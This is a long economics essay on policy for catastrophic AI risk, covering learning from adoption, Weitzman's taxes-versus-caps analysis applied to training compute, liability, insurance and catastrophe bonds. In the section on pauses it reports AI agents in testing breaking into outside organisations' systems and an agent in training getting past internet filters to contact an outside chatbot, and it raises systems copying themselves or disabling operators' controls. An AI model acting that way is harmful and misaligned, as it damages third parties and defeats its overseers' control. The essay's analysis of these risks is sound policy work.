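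For example, suppose harmful AI causes three times as much damage as benefit, and the planner does not discount the second period. Without learning, she should adopt AI if the chance that it is harmful is below 33 percent. If she can learn from using it and reverse the decision, she should adopt it fully as long as that chance is no more than 50 percent.

If she cannot reverse course, she should adopt it fully only up to 20 percent. At 30 percent, 58 percent of possible users should adopt it in the first period, and at 35 percent, 46 percent should. Above about 38 percent, she should refuse. (The formulas in Gans's draft put the cutoffs for refusing at 100 percent in the reversible case and 43 percent in the irreversible one. These appear to be algebra slips, since the first would have her adopt a technology that she knew to be harmful.)

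Charlier's earlier paper on genetically modified organisms, *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, similarly showed that the usual case for waiting can disappear if new information comes only from making an irreversible commitment.

Which assumption is better depends on the harm. Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without real market use. Gans accepts that lab learning works when lab conditions resemble those outside, as with drugs and building codes. He expects it to work less well when the harm depends on how people respond to a technology over time. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they concede that early adoption might speed up learning.

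Small trials are a compromise, and Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends them over a pause. Their value depends on how quickly information grows with scale. In Gans's model, a trial with 1 percent of users has only a 1 percent chance of revealing a harm. The actual chance is higher for a fault that shows up in almost any use, but it may be lower for one that appears only when millions of copies interact.

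Gans also favours funding a variety of designs, even if one dominates the market, to make adoption easier to reverse. If every developer builds on the same design, a regulator who discovers a serious flaw may have no alternative to offer.

### Does the warning come in time?

In both models, society can still act when it discovers the harm, so neither fits an extinction risk that gives no earlier sign. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the disaster arrives on the same date whether or not anyone uses the technology, so a patient society can observe it while few sectors are exposed. In Gans's model, the first period may bring losses, but the planner survives into the second.

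Suppose we change one assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, so that half of the possible disasters would give no warning until the technology was in wide use. After 40 quiet years, society should put the chance of a disaster at 12 percent rather than 3 percent. However long the quiet lasted, the figure would never fall below 11 percent. Neither waiting longer nor running a small trial would reveal the remaining danger, and a larger trial might reveal it only by causing a disaster.

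In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks where the training was meant for deployment. It announced this in August, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic (2026) reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

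These pauses resemble the trial year in the worked example. The developers saw a problem, stopped, strengthened their safeguards and resumed at least some of the work. If, as in that example, delaying all of AI's benefits by a year loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of consumption, delaying them by two weeks loses five or six days' worth. A chance of less than 1 percent of discovering whether the risk is high would justify that loss.

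The September incident is a reason not to assume that a restart means the earlier problems are fixed. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that on 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training got past internet filters and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a broader pause. Its monitoring caught the agent, but OpenAI had not closed every route out during the earlier pause.

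The warnings also took time to reach the people who could act on them. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Some of the tests in which Anthropic's models breached outside organisations dated back to April, more than three months before the company disclosed the breaches. A week's delay is tolerable after a contained break-in, but it could be too long if a system is copying itself or disabling its operators' controls.

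These cases show that some dangerous behaviour, but not necessarily all of it, appears early in a milder form. We can't use them to estimate how often a catastrophe would come with a warning, because developers can pause after an incident only if it leaves them able to. A record of successful pauses can therefore contain only survivable failures.

The break-ins also make it harder to separate learning in the lab from learning from use. They happened during tests, before the developers had released the agents for that kind of work, yet outsiders bore some of the harm. A lab test of a system that can reach the internet is partly a deployment, so its risks should count against the benefits of learning.

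For dangers that give no early sign, a pause is useful only if developers spend it looking for them, for example by trying to provoke failures in a sealed environment. In the worked example, a year of such work is worthwhile if it has at least a 19 percent chance of revealing the risk. If the chance is much lower, the developer should not expect to know more in a year than today, and has to decide based on the average risk of 2.8 percent.

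## Taxes or quantity limits for catastrophic AI risk

A government can restrain a dangerous activity by taxing it or capping it. If the government knew what restraint would cost firms, the choice would hardly matter, because it could set a tax with the same effect as any given cap. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman worked out which is better when the government does not know those costs.

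### When the regulator does not know the costs

Suppose the activity is pollution. A tax fixes what firms will pay to cut the last tonne but leaves the size of the cut uncertain. A cap fixes the size of the cut but leaves its cost uncertain. Weitzman measured the advantage of the tax as

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Here Δ is the expected net benefit of the best tax minus that of the best cap. The other terms are:

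- σ², the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, which is the cost of cutting one more tonne;
- C″, how steeply marginal cost rises as firms cut more;
- B″, how the marginal benefit of cutting changes as firms cut more, which is negative because the first cuts prevent the worst damage.

The tax is better than the cap if marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and worse if it is flatter. A larger σ² increases the difference between the two policies but doesn't change which is better.

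For example, suppose a regulator expects the marginal cost to be $50 a tonne once firms have cut 50 million tonnes, and to rise by $1 with each further million. Actual costs are equally likely to be $20 a tonne higher or lower than expected. The marginal benefit at 50 million tonnes is also $50, so the regulator either requires a cut of that size or sets a tax of $50 a tonne. Under the tax, firms cut 30 million tonnes if costs are high and 70 million if they are low. The table compares each policy with what a fully informed regulator would choose.

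| Marginal damage | Ideal cut if costs are high or low (million tonnes) | Loss under the cap | Loss under the tax | Advantage of the tax (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: always $50 a tonne | 30 or 70 | $200 million | 0 | $200 million |
| Steep: falls by $4 with each million tonnes cut | 46 or 54 | $40 million | $640 million | −$600 million |

When every tonne does $50 of harm, a $50 tax leads firms to cut pollution by the right amount, whatever the cuts cost them. But if the harm per tonne rises steeply with pollution, and firms cut only 30 million tonnes, the last tonne they emit does $130 of harm.

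Weitzman noticed that the loss from choosing a tax grows without limit as the marginal benefit curve gets steeper, while a tax has an extremely large advantage over a cap only in a narrow set of cases. He thought this asymmetry would often lead planners to prefer caps as the more conservative choice.

### Why economists favoured a carbon tax

Climate damage depends on the carbon dioxide accumulated in the atmosphere. Yearly emissions were only about 3 percent of the accumulated excess in the figures Newell and Pizer (1998) used in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*. Even stopping emissions for a year would barely change the harm from one more tonne, so the marginal benefit of cutting is nearly flat.

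Newell and Pizer adjusted Weitzman's formula for damage that continues as long as the carbon stays in the air. With their figures, the adjustment gave the slope of the marginal benefit curve about 25 times as much weight, but the curve was still far too flat to favour a cap. It would have had to be 7,300 times as steep for a cap to match a tax over one year, and 360 times as steep over 40 years. Over one year, the tax produced more than three times the net benefit of the cap.

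A threshold can reverse this result. Newell and Pizer's analysis favours a cap now if a large jump in damage is close, but a tax may be better at first, with a cap later, if the jump is far off. Cost surprises that persist from year to year also favour a cap, because errors in emissions then add up instead of cancelling out. Berreby, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Prices versus Quantities Revisited*, found that such surprises matter as much to the choice as the slopes.

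The European Union chose a cap anyway, with permits that firms could trade. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) reports that regulators issued too many permits after the 2005 launch and the price crashed, but that they later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 percent. That fall also reflects other policies and economic change, so it does not measure the effect of the cap alone.

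Governments can also combine the two instruments, as Marc Roberts and Michael Spence proposed in 1976 and Pizer later proposed for climate policy. One way is to set a cap with a ceiling and a floor on the permit price. The regulator sells extra permits at the ceiling and buys permits back at the floor. In the steep case above, a ceiling of $66 and a floor of $34 would produce the ideal cut whether costs were high or low. But a price ceiling lets firms pay to exceed the cap, which is a poor idea if the cap marks a point that nobody should pass.

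### What an AI limit would count

An AI regulator first has to decide what to tax or cap. The obvious candidate is training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Christoph argues that compute is easy to regulate because cloud providers already meter and bill it, while judging a model's capabilities is subjective. He concedes that compute is not itself the harm. The danger depends more directly on a system's capabilities, reach and autonomy.

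Dangerous AI capabilities have no obvious unit to tax. Weitzman pointed out that a tax is at a disadvantage when regulators can't measure something on a continuous scale but can cheaply run a pass-fail test. His example was pollution seeping from open-pit mines, which is almost impossible to meter, although an inspector can easily check whether the mine has installed the right equipment. Similarly, a regulator can test whether an AI system breaks out of a sealed environment, or forbid it to use the internet unsupervised, but cannot charge by the unit for either.

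Current laws use compute mainly as a trigger for regulatory duties. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives the thresholds as 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in the United States, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also uses the higher figure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes the duties such thresholds can trigger, including reporting, capability tests and monitoring for incidents. A developer that meets these duties can train as large a model as it likes. In Weitzman's terms, the trigger is therefore closer to a fixed fee for exceeding the threshold than to a cap.

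Some proposals go further. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would let only developers that submit to oversight train potentially risky frontier systems, and suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on taking part. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a true quantity limit, a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would track chips and their users and cut off the compute needed to train dangerously powerful systems.

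### A danger threshold in an unknown place

The accumulation argument for a carbon tax does not apply to training compute. If training compute grew fourfold every year, the latest year would make up three-quarters of all the compute ever used, compared with 3 percent for carbon. Developers' decisions in a single year could then take them from a safe level of compute to a dangerous one. Newell and Pizer's general case for taxes also weakens when the accumulated stock is less than 20 times the yearly flow.

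This does not by itself make marginal damage steep. Suppose the only damage in the pollution example is a $5 billion disaster, which happens if firms cut less than some critical amount. If the regulator knows this amount is 48 million tonnes, it should require exactly that cut. To achieve the same cut when costs are high, a tax would have to be $68 a tonne, and firms would then cut 88 million tonnes if costs were low. On average, the tax would cost $960 million more than the cap.

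Now suppose the critical amount is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 100 million tonnes. Each million tonnes cut lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth $50 million, or $50 a tonne. Marginal damage is flat again, and the tax is better by the $200 million in the table. The chance of disaster averages 50 percent under both policies, but the tax costs firms less to comply with because they cut more when cutting is cheap.

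The same reasoning applies to extinction, because expected utility is linear in its probability. The expected marginal damage from compute is the loss from catastrophe times the probability that the next unit of compute crosses the threshold. The marginal damage curve is steep only where that probability changes quickly as compute increases, so a threshold is a strong argument for a cap only if regulators have a good idea of where it is.

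Developers have already trained models up to a certain size without a catastrophe, so any threshold for catastrophe probably lies higher, unless the harm is delayed. The estimated danger therefore jumps once training runs exceed the largest so far, which gives some support to a cap near that level. Beyond it, nobody knows enough to say that one particular limit is much safer than a slightly higher one.

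### When the technology surprises everyone

A better argument for a cap is that Weitzman's formula assumes errors about the costs of restraint are unrelated to errors about its benefits, and in AI they are probably related. If a new training method makes compute unexpectedly productive, developers lose more by holding back, but the systems they could build are also more dangerous. Under a tax, they would train more when restraint was most valuable.

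Weitzman showed that this kind of correlation favours a cap. In the flat example, suppose that whenever the cost of restraint turns out $20 higher or lower than expected, the damage from each tonne differs by $10 in the same direction. The tax and the cap are then equally good. If damage moves by more than half as much as cost, the cap is better even though marginal damage is flat.

Nobody has measured how AI developers would respond to a tax, and that uncertainty also affects the choice between a tax and a cap. In the steep example, suppose that firms' response to each dollar of tax is equally likely to be half or one and a half times what the regulator expects. The cap's advantage then rises from $600 million to $800 million under Weitzman's extended formula.

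A regulator who wants to guard against the worst case has a further reason to prefer a limit. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, considers a regulator who knows the average harm from a product but not which users cause most of it. A tax mainly deters the people who want the product least, and in the worst case they do little harm. The best policy against that case is a ceiling on each person's use. A uniform tax can be better if the regulator knows that the people who want the product most do less harm than others. For AI the opposite seems more likely, because the developers who would pay most for compute are probably building the most capable systems.

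These arguments favour limiting whatever causes the danger, but compute is an increasingly poor measure of that danger. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over three years, or in just over two if the halving took eight months. Regulators would have to lower a compute cap at the same pace to hold capability constant. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes raising its threshold over time, so that it covers only a few frontier systems. That makes sense for a threshold that determines which leading developers to regulate, but raising a cap meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach would defeat its purpose.

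A fixed limit on training also doesn't restrict later gains in capability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that AI capabilities increasingly depend on the software around a model and the compute used to run it. *Meek Models* adds that returns to scale diminish, so developers with much less compute may eventually catch up with the leaders. A compute cap could still give regulators time, but they would need to use it to put other controls in place.

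### Taxes on AI use and tradable permits

Most proposed AI taxes have purposes other than reducing catastrophic risk. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recommend a surcharge on tokens, the pieces of text that models process, because automation could shrink governments' tax base and lower living standards. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht, 2026) reports that the economist Anton Korinek told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of a compute tax had recently become much more mainstream. Korinek and Lee Lockwood distinguish between taxing the final users of AI and taxing the computing equipment itself, according to Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*. Only a tax on compute would directly make a dangerous training run more expensive.

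Even then, the effect could be brief. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, the blogger Zvi argues that a tax would not help against a sudden jump in capabilities and that the falling price of compute would soon offset the tax. If that price halved every two years, a 100 percent tax would only return it to its level two years earlier.

AI also has far fewer firms to regulate than carbon, where the large number of polluters makes taxes attractive. A reply to *Data taxation*, a forum proposal for taxing large training runs, argued that a tax suits billions of scattered actors, whereas probably fewer than five firms have a realistic chance of winning the race to artificial general intelligence. Weitzman's formula for several firms partly supports this. In the steep example, a tax beats separate quotas if there are more than four firms with unrelated costs, because it shifts the cuts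 to whoever can make them most cheaply. But firms that use similar technology tend to have similar cost surprises, and if these are identical, the formula treats the firms as one. The leading AI developers are closer to that case than to having unrelated costs.

Tradable permits also shift cuts to the firms that can make them at the lowest cost, while keeping the total fixed. Christoph proposes a cap on the total compute for high-stakes training runs, with permits that developers can trade. A developer with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute, so it would save money by investing in safety. He acknowledges that developers might split their training into smaller pieces to avoid the rules. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a similar market, but to reduce energy use and help smaller companies compete.

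Trading works for carbon because a tonne does the same harm whoever emits it, but ten small training runs are probably not as dangerous as one run ten times the size. If ten developers each had permits for 10^26 operations, one could buy the others' permits and train a model with 10^27 operations without changing the total. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed limits can be better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. If the danger comes from the largest system, the regulator needs a limit on each run as well as on the total.

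### Liability, testing and approval

Few economics papers apply Weitzman's 1974 result directly to AI. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) compare their results with his but find a different reason for preferring quantity limits. In their model, taxes fail because developers expect their systems to do less harm than the rest of society expects, and regulators cannot observe how optimistic developers are.

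Liability acts as a price that developers pay after harm occurs. Liability leads developers to the right decisions if they agree with society about the risks and can pay for the harm. But suppose a system is worth $10 to each user, and the regulator sees a 1 percent chance that it does $2,000 of harm per user. The regulator would not release it, because the expected harm of $20 per user exceeds the benefit. A developer who puts the chance at 0.1 percent expects to pay only $2 per user in damages and releases it.

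Bankruptcy weakens liability further. If a developer can lose no more than the $10 it earns from each user, it would expect to pay just 10 cents per user even if it shared the regulator's view. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this favours measures that apply before the harm, such as testing, approval or compulsory insurance.

A tax charged in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate of the harm, works better. In this example, a charge of $20 per user would stop the release. But this tax doesn't settle how widely to test a system first. As in Gans's model, a larger trial is more likely to reveal the harm but exposes more people to it. An optimistic developer expects the trial to end in a profitable release, so it tests on too many people. A tax could correct this if the regulator knew the developer's beliefs, but the developer would exaggerate its worry to pay less.

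Guerreiro and colleagues propose limiting the number of users in the trial and then allowing or forbidding a wider release, depending on the results. In their model, this achieves the best outcome without any knowledge of the developer's beliefs, even if the developer cannot pay for the damage. They also show that a tax could do the same if it took all the revenue of any developer that departed from the ideal plan, though such a tax would effectively be a quantity limit.

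The result depends on the details of the model. An earlier version of the paper (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome if tests were cheap. According to the 2026 version, Gans later found that taxes set in advance can achieve the best outcome in a model without these hidden differences in belief.

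Guerreiro and colleagues see the EU's approach, which combines supervised trials with bans on some uses, as closer to their solution than that of the United States, which relies more on liability. Developers also limit some releases voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before releasing it more widely.

The proposal's main weakness for catastrophic risk is its assumption that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, which means a small trial can do only a little damage. But a system that can copy itself or attack outside computers could cause a catastrophe with no users at all, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were still in testing. To control this risk, a regulator would have to require approval earlier, before a developer trains the system or connects it to the internet.

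## Preventing an AI catastrophe or insuring against it

Weitzman wanted climate policy to look more like catastrophe insurance, and after his death UnHerd summed up his view as "a kind of planetary fire insurance". The comparison is a good reason to take unlikely disasters seriously. Cutting emissions differs from fire insurance, though, because it makes extreme warming less likely but compensates nobody if the warming happens anyway.

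### Three ways to deal with a loss

In 1972, the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished three responses to risk:

- Market insurance moves money to people who suffer a loss from people who don't.
- Self-insurance makes the loss smaller, as sprinklers do.
- Self-protection makes the loss less likely, as safe wiring does.

Cutting emissions is mainly self-protection, while building sea walls is self-insurance. For AI, testing a system before release is self-protection, and keeping power grids able to run without AI is self-insurance. Ihori and McGuire's *National Self-Insurance and Self-Protection Against Adversity* studies countries that have to rely on these two because they have no market insurance. The world as a whole is always in that position because there is no outsider to insure it.

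The best-known results about insurance do not apply to prevention. If insurers sell cover at its expected cost, every risk-averse person buys full cover. If they charge more, people who are more risk-averse buy more cover. Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, showed that greater risk aversion also increases self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, but does not necessarily increase self-protection, which reduces its probability.

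Suppose someone with an income of 100 has a 50 percent chance of losing 80, and spending 10 would lower that chance to 35 percent. The spending would cut the expected loss by 12, so a risk-neutral person would choose it. A person with η = 2 would refuse, because if the loss happened anyway, they would be left with 10 instead of 20, and for them that harm outweighs the benefit of the lower probability.

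Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *Risk and Choice*, compare self-protection, or spending to make a loss less likely, to buying a raffle ticket, because the buyer pays a sure cost only to improve the odds. With the quadratic utility function that Dionne and Eeckhoudt used, risk aversion increases self-protection only if the chance of loss is below one-half. Most estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are below that, so risk aversion may often increase spending on prevention, but the cutoff varies with the utility function.

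The result also depends on when the money is spent. In the example, the spending and the loss come out of the same income, but society pays for AI safety before any catastrophe. If the person with η at 2 pays the 10 today and the loss would come out of next year's income, the spending adds about five times as much utility as it takes away. Gollier and colleagues describe a similar reversal for prudence, the tendency to save more when the future is uncertain. Prudence can reduce self-protection when the cost and the loss fall in the same period, but increases it when the cost comes first.

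Greater risk aversion can reduce spending to prevent extinction, even when the cost comes first. In the value-of-life calculation, with λ fixed, society would pay less to remove a large risk of extinction at η = 3 than at η = 2, because the same sacrifice reduces welfare more while the value of the lives saved stays the same.

People may also want to protect something without wanting to insure it. Cook and Graham explained why a rational person typically does not fully insure irreplaceable goods, those for which money cannot buy a substitute. Parents would pay a great deal to keep a child safe but have little use for a payout if the child dies. A lack of demand for extinction insurance is therefore no evidence that people place little value on preventing extinction.

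### Why markets cannot cover the extreme tail

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance a year of losing $10 million to an AI failure. If the failures are independent, an insurer that covers all the firms expects 100 claims a year, costing $1 billion. In the worst year in 200, the standard European regulators use, it would face about 127 claims, so it needs about $270 million of capital beyond the expected claims.

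Now suppose all the firms use the same AI model, which has a 1 percent chance each year of failing for everyone at once. Expected claims are still $1 billion a year, but the insurer needs another $99 billion to survive the failure. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year for putting capital at risk, the insurer has to charge each firm about $595,000 instead of $101,000 to break even.

A fat tail raises the capital requirement further. Under a normal distribution, an insurer that wants to survive the worst year in 1,000, rather than the worst in 200, needs about 20 percent more capital beyond expected claims. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.7, the estimate for data breaches, it needs about ten times as much. When the exponent is below 1, pooling increases the capital needed for each risk. An insurer covering 100 independent risks with an exponent of 0.7 needs about seven times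 as much capital for each as it would for one alone, because the largest loss dominates the total.

A limit on each policy solves this problem for the insurer by leaving the extreme losses with someone else. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, can take on some of them, but they held only about $700 billion of capital worldwide at the end of 2024, according to the broker Aon. At $10 million a life, that would compensate for about 70,000 deaths. A catastrophe that wrecked the economy would also destroy the value of the shares and bonds that insurers hold to pay claims, so they could all fail together. Insurance could not compensate for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive claims.

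### How insurers treat AI in 2026

Most AI losses so far have been small enough to insure. Many older policies cover them without mentioning AI, an arrangement called "silent AI". The law firm Jones Day (2026) explained in *“A-Eye” On Coverage* that a general liability policy may cover an accident involving a self-driving car, for example, and a cyber policy may cover a breach of biometric data.

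Insurers are now deciding how much of this risk to cover. In January 2026, the organisation that writes standard policy wording for most American commercial insurers introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* reports that one of them, form CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. A narrower form excludes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation.

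Some insurers have asked for broader exclusions. According to the newsletter article *The coverage gap*, WR Berkley proposed to exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG also asked for permission to exclude AI claims, but told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions immediately.

*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies, often without customers noticing.

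These exclusions do not prove that AI losses have a fat tail. Jones Day points out that insurers are also trying to sell AI cover as a separate product. Removing it from ordinary policies creates demand for that product. Still, insurers do worry about correlated losses. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that they could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. But *The coverage gap* explains that they cannot price the danger of a fault in a widely used model that causes thousands of claims at once.

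The new AI insurance policies are small. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers that specialise in AI estimate the leading developers' potential liabilities at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers stand to gain from high estimates, but even a $10 billion liability would be 200 times Munich Re's limit. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

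### Capped liability with state backing

Some industry officials want the US government to cover AI liabilities that are too large for private insurers. The government did this for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers would provide only $60 million of cover, so the government promised another $500 million and capped liability for each accident at $560 million.

The nuclear industry has since taken over the government's share. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all American reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress has to decide whether to provide more compensation.

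This arrangement gives each operator a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. It also guarantees victims some compensation without anyone having to determine which company was at fault. But in the worst accidents, victims and taxpayers bear the costs above the cap. In 2016, the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about $190 billion, roughly 12 times the American cap.

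A shared fund would be harder to build for AI because there are so few leading developers. To raise $16 billion, five developers would have to contribute about $3 billion each. The largest could probably afford that in an ordinary year, but a catastrophe that crashed the market for AI could leave them all short of money when the payment was due.

State backing can also encourage developers to take risks if they get it for free. In 2024, Cristian Trout proposed that the government insure developers against otherwise uninsurable AI risks and charge them a fee based on surveys of experts, including the developers' own. The fee would work like the advance tax from the previous section. It could discourage dangerous projects even if the government could never pay for the harm, but the fee would be only as accurate as the experts' estimates. Carpenter and colleagues likewise argue that a government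 that may have to pay for AI damage needs to know how large the losses could be and how likely they are.

### Charging developers through the courts

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts use smaller accidents to make developers pay for the risk of catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Ordinary damages compensate victims for the harm they suffered. Weil would add punitive damages when the same behaviour could have caused an uninsurable disaster.

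Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that does $100 million of harm. It also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people, a loss of $10 trillion at $10 million a life. The expected loss from the larger disaster is $100 million. To make the developer face that cost in advance, a court would have to add $10 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, because that accident has only a 1 percent chance of happening.

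A leading developer might be able to pay $10 billion. But if the larger danger were a 1 in a million chance of killing all 340 million Americans, the same calculation would give $340 billion, and most developers would go bankrupt before paying that much.

American law is another obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In the first example, the ratio is 100 to 1. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and nobody could sue if a system's first serious failure killed everyone.

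Weil also suggests requiring developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. Developers would then have to convince an insurer before deployment instead of a court afterwards. But if no insurer will sell the required cover, the rule would in effect ban deployment. A requirement of $10 billion would probably do this in the 2026 market.

### Insurers as private regulators

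Supporters of AI insurance hope it will make developers safer as well as compensate victims. *The coverage gap* claims that insurers could regulate AI faster than any government. Insurers often run simulations to estimate a system's error rate, and Hindustan Times describes the result as a de facto audit of the technology.

The theory of how insurance affects prevention goes back to Ehrlich and Becker. Healthcare Economist explains that insurance can create moral hazard, weakening the incentive to prevent losses, especially when insurers can't observe what their customers do. But if premiums reflect customers' precautions, insurance can strengthen that incentive.

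Suppose a firm with $2 million of assets has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 million of harm, and a $40,000 safeguard would halve that chance. An uninsured firm can lose only its assets, so it values the safeguard at $10,000 and doesn't buy it. If the law requires full insurance but the insurer can't tell whether the firm has the safeguard, the firm gains nothing by buying the safeguard. If the insurer can check, the safeguard lowers the premium by $50,000, and the firm buys it.

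This incentive does not extend beyond the policy limit. Suppose a safeguard would halve a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. It would save society $5 million a year on average, but an insurer with a $50 million limit only $2,500. The insurer therefore has almost no reason to reward the precautions that matter most for catastrophic risk.

Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent even for ordinary losses. In 2021, the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had done less to improve security than policymakers and businesses might have hoped. Insurers competing for customers had little reason to demand expensive precautions. They also reimbursed ransoms, which critics said helped fund further attacks.

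Many insurers raised prices and began requiring basic precautions, such as a second login step, after ransomware losses surged around 2020. So insurers can influence security, but in this case they did so only after paying many claims, and they cannot learn about an AI catastrophe that way.

Insurers may also need to learn which precautions work for AI. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports that standard cybersecurity measures did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents. This figure needs independent confirmation because the article is about Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with better evidence. The article's title also suggests a limit on exclusions as a form of regulation, since losing cover could make a company more careful only if the company knows it has lost it.

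### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers and governments can pass some extreme risks to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance and receive interest. If a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of the money, which goes to the issuer. Because the money is already set aside, the payout does not depend on an insurer staying solvent.

The bonds need a clear trigger. The World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds in 2017, but they did not pay out for Covid-19 until April 2020, after the disease had spread around the world. An AI bond would be harder to design. It could pay out after a certain number of deaths, for example, but people might dispute for years whether AI had caused them.

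Hurricane bonds attract investors partly because hurricanes have little effect on the rest of their wealth, whereas an AI catastrophe could have a large effect. If a bond has a 1 percent chance each year of losing all its value, investors whose consumption would not otherwise change need about 1 percent a year on top of the normal interest rate. At η = 2, they need about 4 percent if the disaster would also halve their consumption, and about 100 percent if it would reduce their consumption by 90 percent. At 100 percent, the issuer would pay investors as much each year as it could keep if the disaster happened.

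The price of such a bond could give the public a useful estimate of the chance of a moderate AI disaster, but not of extinction. An investor who expected everyone to die would have no reason to demand a higher return, because nobody would be alive to spend it.

### AI shares and transfers

Investors can also buy AI shares, which Chen treats as a partial hedge against losing out in a richer economy, but the hedge can fail when households need it most.

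In one of Chen's examples, a sudden advance multiplies total consumption by ten but cuts the typical household's share to a twentieth of its previous level, so the household's consumption halves. AI shares would pay far more just when households were poorer. Even if the yearly probability of such an advance is only 0.5 percent, households in the model value this protection so highly that the shares have no finite price.

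The government could provide the missing insurance by promising to tax AI owners and transfer the money to households that lose out. In the same example, a 30 percent tax on AI owners' consumption would leave the household with 3.5 times its original consumption, even if 27 percent of the revenue went to waste. Chen suggests designing such transfers before they are needed. Unlike emissions cuts or safety tests, these transfers are insurance because they pay people after the loss. They work only if AI has made the economy much richer and the government can still tax AI owners.

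## How causes, timing and actors differ between climate change and AI

Insurance designed for hurricanes and taxes designed for carbon fit AI poorly, partly because the dangers arise in different ways. Five differences between climate change and AI also each affect a step in the argument that the tail dominates. In the table, a difference strengthens the comparison if it makes the step it affects at least as convincing for AI as for climate change.

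| Difference | Step it changes | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AI danger has no agreed measure | Calculating how policy changes the tail | Weakens it |
| AI systems may respond to safeguards | Learning from experience | Strengthens it |
| AI harm could arrive within years | Discounting the loss | Strengthens it |
| A few companies build the leading systems | Getting someone to reduce the risk | Mixed |
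| AI might reduce some risks | Counting the cost of prevention | Weakens it |

### A measured gas and an unmeasured danger

Climate scientists can measure past carbon dioxide levels directly, using air bubbles in Antarctic ice that hold an 800,000-year record. Weitzman ranked this record among the best data on past climates because researchers have to infer almost everything else, including temperature. In that record, carbon dioxide never rose by more than 25 parts per million in a thousand years, but by his figures it had risen by more than that in the ten years before he wrote. Physics links the gas to warming through climate sensitivity, and researchers agree on what that quantity is, although they don't know its exact value.

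AI has no such chain from cause to harm. In the lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Leigh models the probability of extinction as rising with a stock of dangerous capability and falling with a stock of defensive capacity. That is plausible, but neither stock has a unit, so nobody can tell whether dangerous capability has doubled or what a doubling would do. Looking inside the systems may not help much either. Leigh reports that only 20 percent of AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least even odds that users in 2028 would know the true reasons for a typical leading system's decisions.

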